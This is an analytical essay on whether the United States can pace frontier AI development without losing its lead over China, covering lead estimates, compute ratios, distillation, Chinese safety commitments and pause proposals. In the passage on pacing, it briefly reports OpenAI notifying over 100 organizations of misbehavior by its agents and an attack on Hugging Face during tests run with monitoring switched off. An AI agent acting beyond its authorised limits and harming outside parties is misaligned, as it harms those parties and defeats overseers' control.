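The most common argument against slowing down is that China won't. The strength of this argument depends partly on the size of the American lead, which is estimated at about three to nine months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major model with downloadable weights trails proprietary models, based on when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind by this measure. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored about 9% higher. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

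Other estimates are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put China's downloadable models four months behind. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and cracks down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, but that figure doesn't show how long the gap would take to close.

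Raschka's 93 days probably underestimates the real lead because, as he notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If an American company finishes a model and holds it back for two months, the measured lead shrinks by two months even though Chinese developers haven't improved.

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", argued in June that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months over China through too much regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he dared the companies to slow down before any law required it. The dare fits badly with his warning, because a voluntary slowdown would use up the lead as fast as a compulsory one. Perhaps he doubted that any company would accept.

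If Chinese developers keep working at full speed, American companies will lose their lead if they delay their own progress by as long as that lead. A four-week deployment delay like the one for GPT-6 Astra is much shorter than a three-month lead. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days might use up a three-month lead, since Lifland estimates it would delay major milestones by two to five months. A cap that delayed progress by a year would use up even a nine-month lead.

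Many safety rules would have a much smaller effect than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. That is a good answer to Sacks on testing and reporting, but it doesn't apply to a cap that takes most of a company's computing power away from research.

### The argument from computing power

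*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, makes the most detailed case that the United States can slow down without losing its advantage over China. It argues that the real advantage is computing power, not a research lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, which would need years to catch up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument.

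Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. That makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the speed of discovery. The American company could therefore give up some of its research computing and still keep pace.

If companies in both countries use about two-thirds of their computing power to improve their models, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company's research would keep pace with its Chinese counterpart's under a research compute cap of about 19%. Under the stricter cap of 15%, its research would be about 11% slower than its counterpart's. It would then lose a month of its lead roughly every nine months, which is much less alarming than Sacks's warning.

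The result depends on the size of the advantage. RAND put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. If the gap between individual companies shrank in proportion, the break-even cap would rise to about 26%. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only about 3 to 1, although according to the paper the real gap is larger.

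Parrack also expects the advantage to matter after the research is done. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies for business or defense. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. If four American companies each ran a research effort of that size, instead of just one, the ratio would be 14.

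Parrack takes up three objections.

**China might pool its computing power when American companies can't.** Parrack thinks each leading American company could match a Chinese effort that used half of China's computing power with "a small fraction" of its own. The fraction depends on the company's share of American computing power. A company with a quarter of the total would need 22% of its own, and one with a tenth would need 56%, so neither could keep up under a 15% cap. The government would have to relax the cap or let American companies pool their research too, which competition law makes difficult.

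**Export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.** Chinese factories probably couldn't replace the restricted chips soon. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad, and a decision in Washington to sell China more chips are more realistic dangers. In an Anthropic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies catch up after American officials fail to tighten the rules. A slowdown that relies on America's advantage in computing power therefore needs the controls to hold until it ends.

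**The United States might lose its lead by accident.** American officials can test a Chinese model once it is public, but they may know little about unreleased ones. If the lead is three months and they notice a Chinese advance two months late, they have one month to respond. Parrack suggests that the United States could increase its lead by using, for example, twice as much computing power for research as China does. This would leave a margin for error, and companies could move chips back from customers to research in an emergency. But officials would need a good estimate of how much computing power China was using for research.

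The lead over China also depends on more than computing power. ARI's *The Weakest Link* argues that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, and points to China's strengths in energy, data and talent. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that America's four largest data-center companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. It also says that China is taking a different approach, in which computing power may not be decisive.

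Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow the United States at all. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of this. But OpenAI's monitoring software was off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a slower company could have made the same mistake.

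### Less to copy

Raschka's figures show Chinese developers getting closer to American companies. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November 2026. If American companies really do research 1.9 times as fast, the gap should be growing, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference somehow.

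Copying is one likely explanation for Chinese companies' progress. US agencies have accused six of them of training on American models, although analysts told Fortune that this wasn't the only reason. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credits their efficiency. *America First* notes that Chinese developers have pioneered techniques that American companies now use, but still calls it very plausible that slowing American models would slow open models elsewhere.

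In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. Lifland and colleagues had argued in August that slower American progress would reduce what China gets from the United States.

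A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose both countries now progress at the same speed, and let f be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. If American companies slow to half speed and f is one half, Chinese developers slow to three-quarters speed. A three-month lead then lasts a year, instead of the six months it would last if f were zero. In that year American companies make what would have been six months of progress, so the slowdown has delayed them by six months. In general, they can delay their progress by the lead divided by (1 − f) before China draws level.

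| American lead | No Chinese progress depends on the US | Half does | Three-quarters does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. With a nine-month lead, the United States could take a year without falling behind if a quarter of Chinese progress depends on American progress. With a three-month lead, the share would have to be three-quarters. Nobody knows the true share well. Schaeffer and tilmanr consider distillation plausibly important and relatively fixable. If the United States stopped it, Chinese developers would progress more slowly, but their progress would also depend less on American progress.

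Theft could make this calculation irrelevant, because a stolen model can erase a lead overnight. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a security startup, broke into OpenAI in July through two employee accounts. Harjas concludes that American companies shouldn't push the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. Parrack also counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing. The security argument is one of the better replies to Sacks, because racing ahead with weak security could help China more than slowing down would.

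### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also made safety promises by signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that these commitments closely resembled the Seoul commitments, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed at the summit that May. The signatories agreed to attack their own models to look for severe dangers, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal safety teams. They also promised to protect data and critical infrastructure and take suitable precautions with open-source models.

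The Chinese text has no equivalent of the main Seoul promise, which is to set thresholds for intolerable risk and decide what to do if a model crosses them. A Chinese company could therefore keep every promise in the Chinese text without delaying a release. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen such limits as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

However, the Chinese government may be able to turn these promises into rules more easily than Western governments can. A think tank under the industry ministry announced the commitments, and an alliance that the ministry guides led the work on them. An earlier pledge from the same alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from its training data also suggests that some Chinese developers will accept a modest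 loss of performance for safety.

### How much time is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both worry about China, but they disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows, while seeking safety agreements with China and keeping export controls. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

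Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. Larsen and Dean think their cap could gain a year, but even that would fall well short. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

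That fallback is close to Amodei's plan, so the practical disagreement is mostly about what to try first. The AI Futures Project's order is riskier if talks drag on, because a complete pause uses up the lead faster than a partial slowdown. Amodei's order is riskier if alignment takes five years, because even a nine-month lead, with half of Chinese progress depending on the United States, would run out long before the work was finished.

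A deal would also have to offer China something. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which would call for China to slow down while the United States kept its lead and the export controls that help preserve it.
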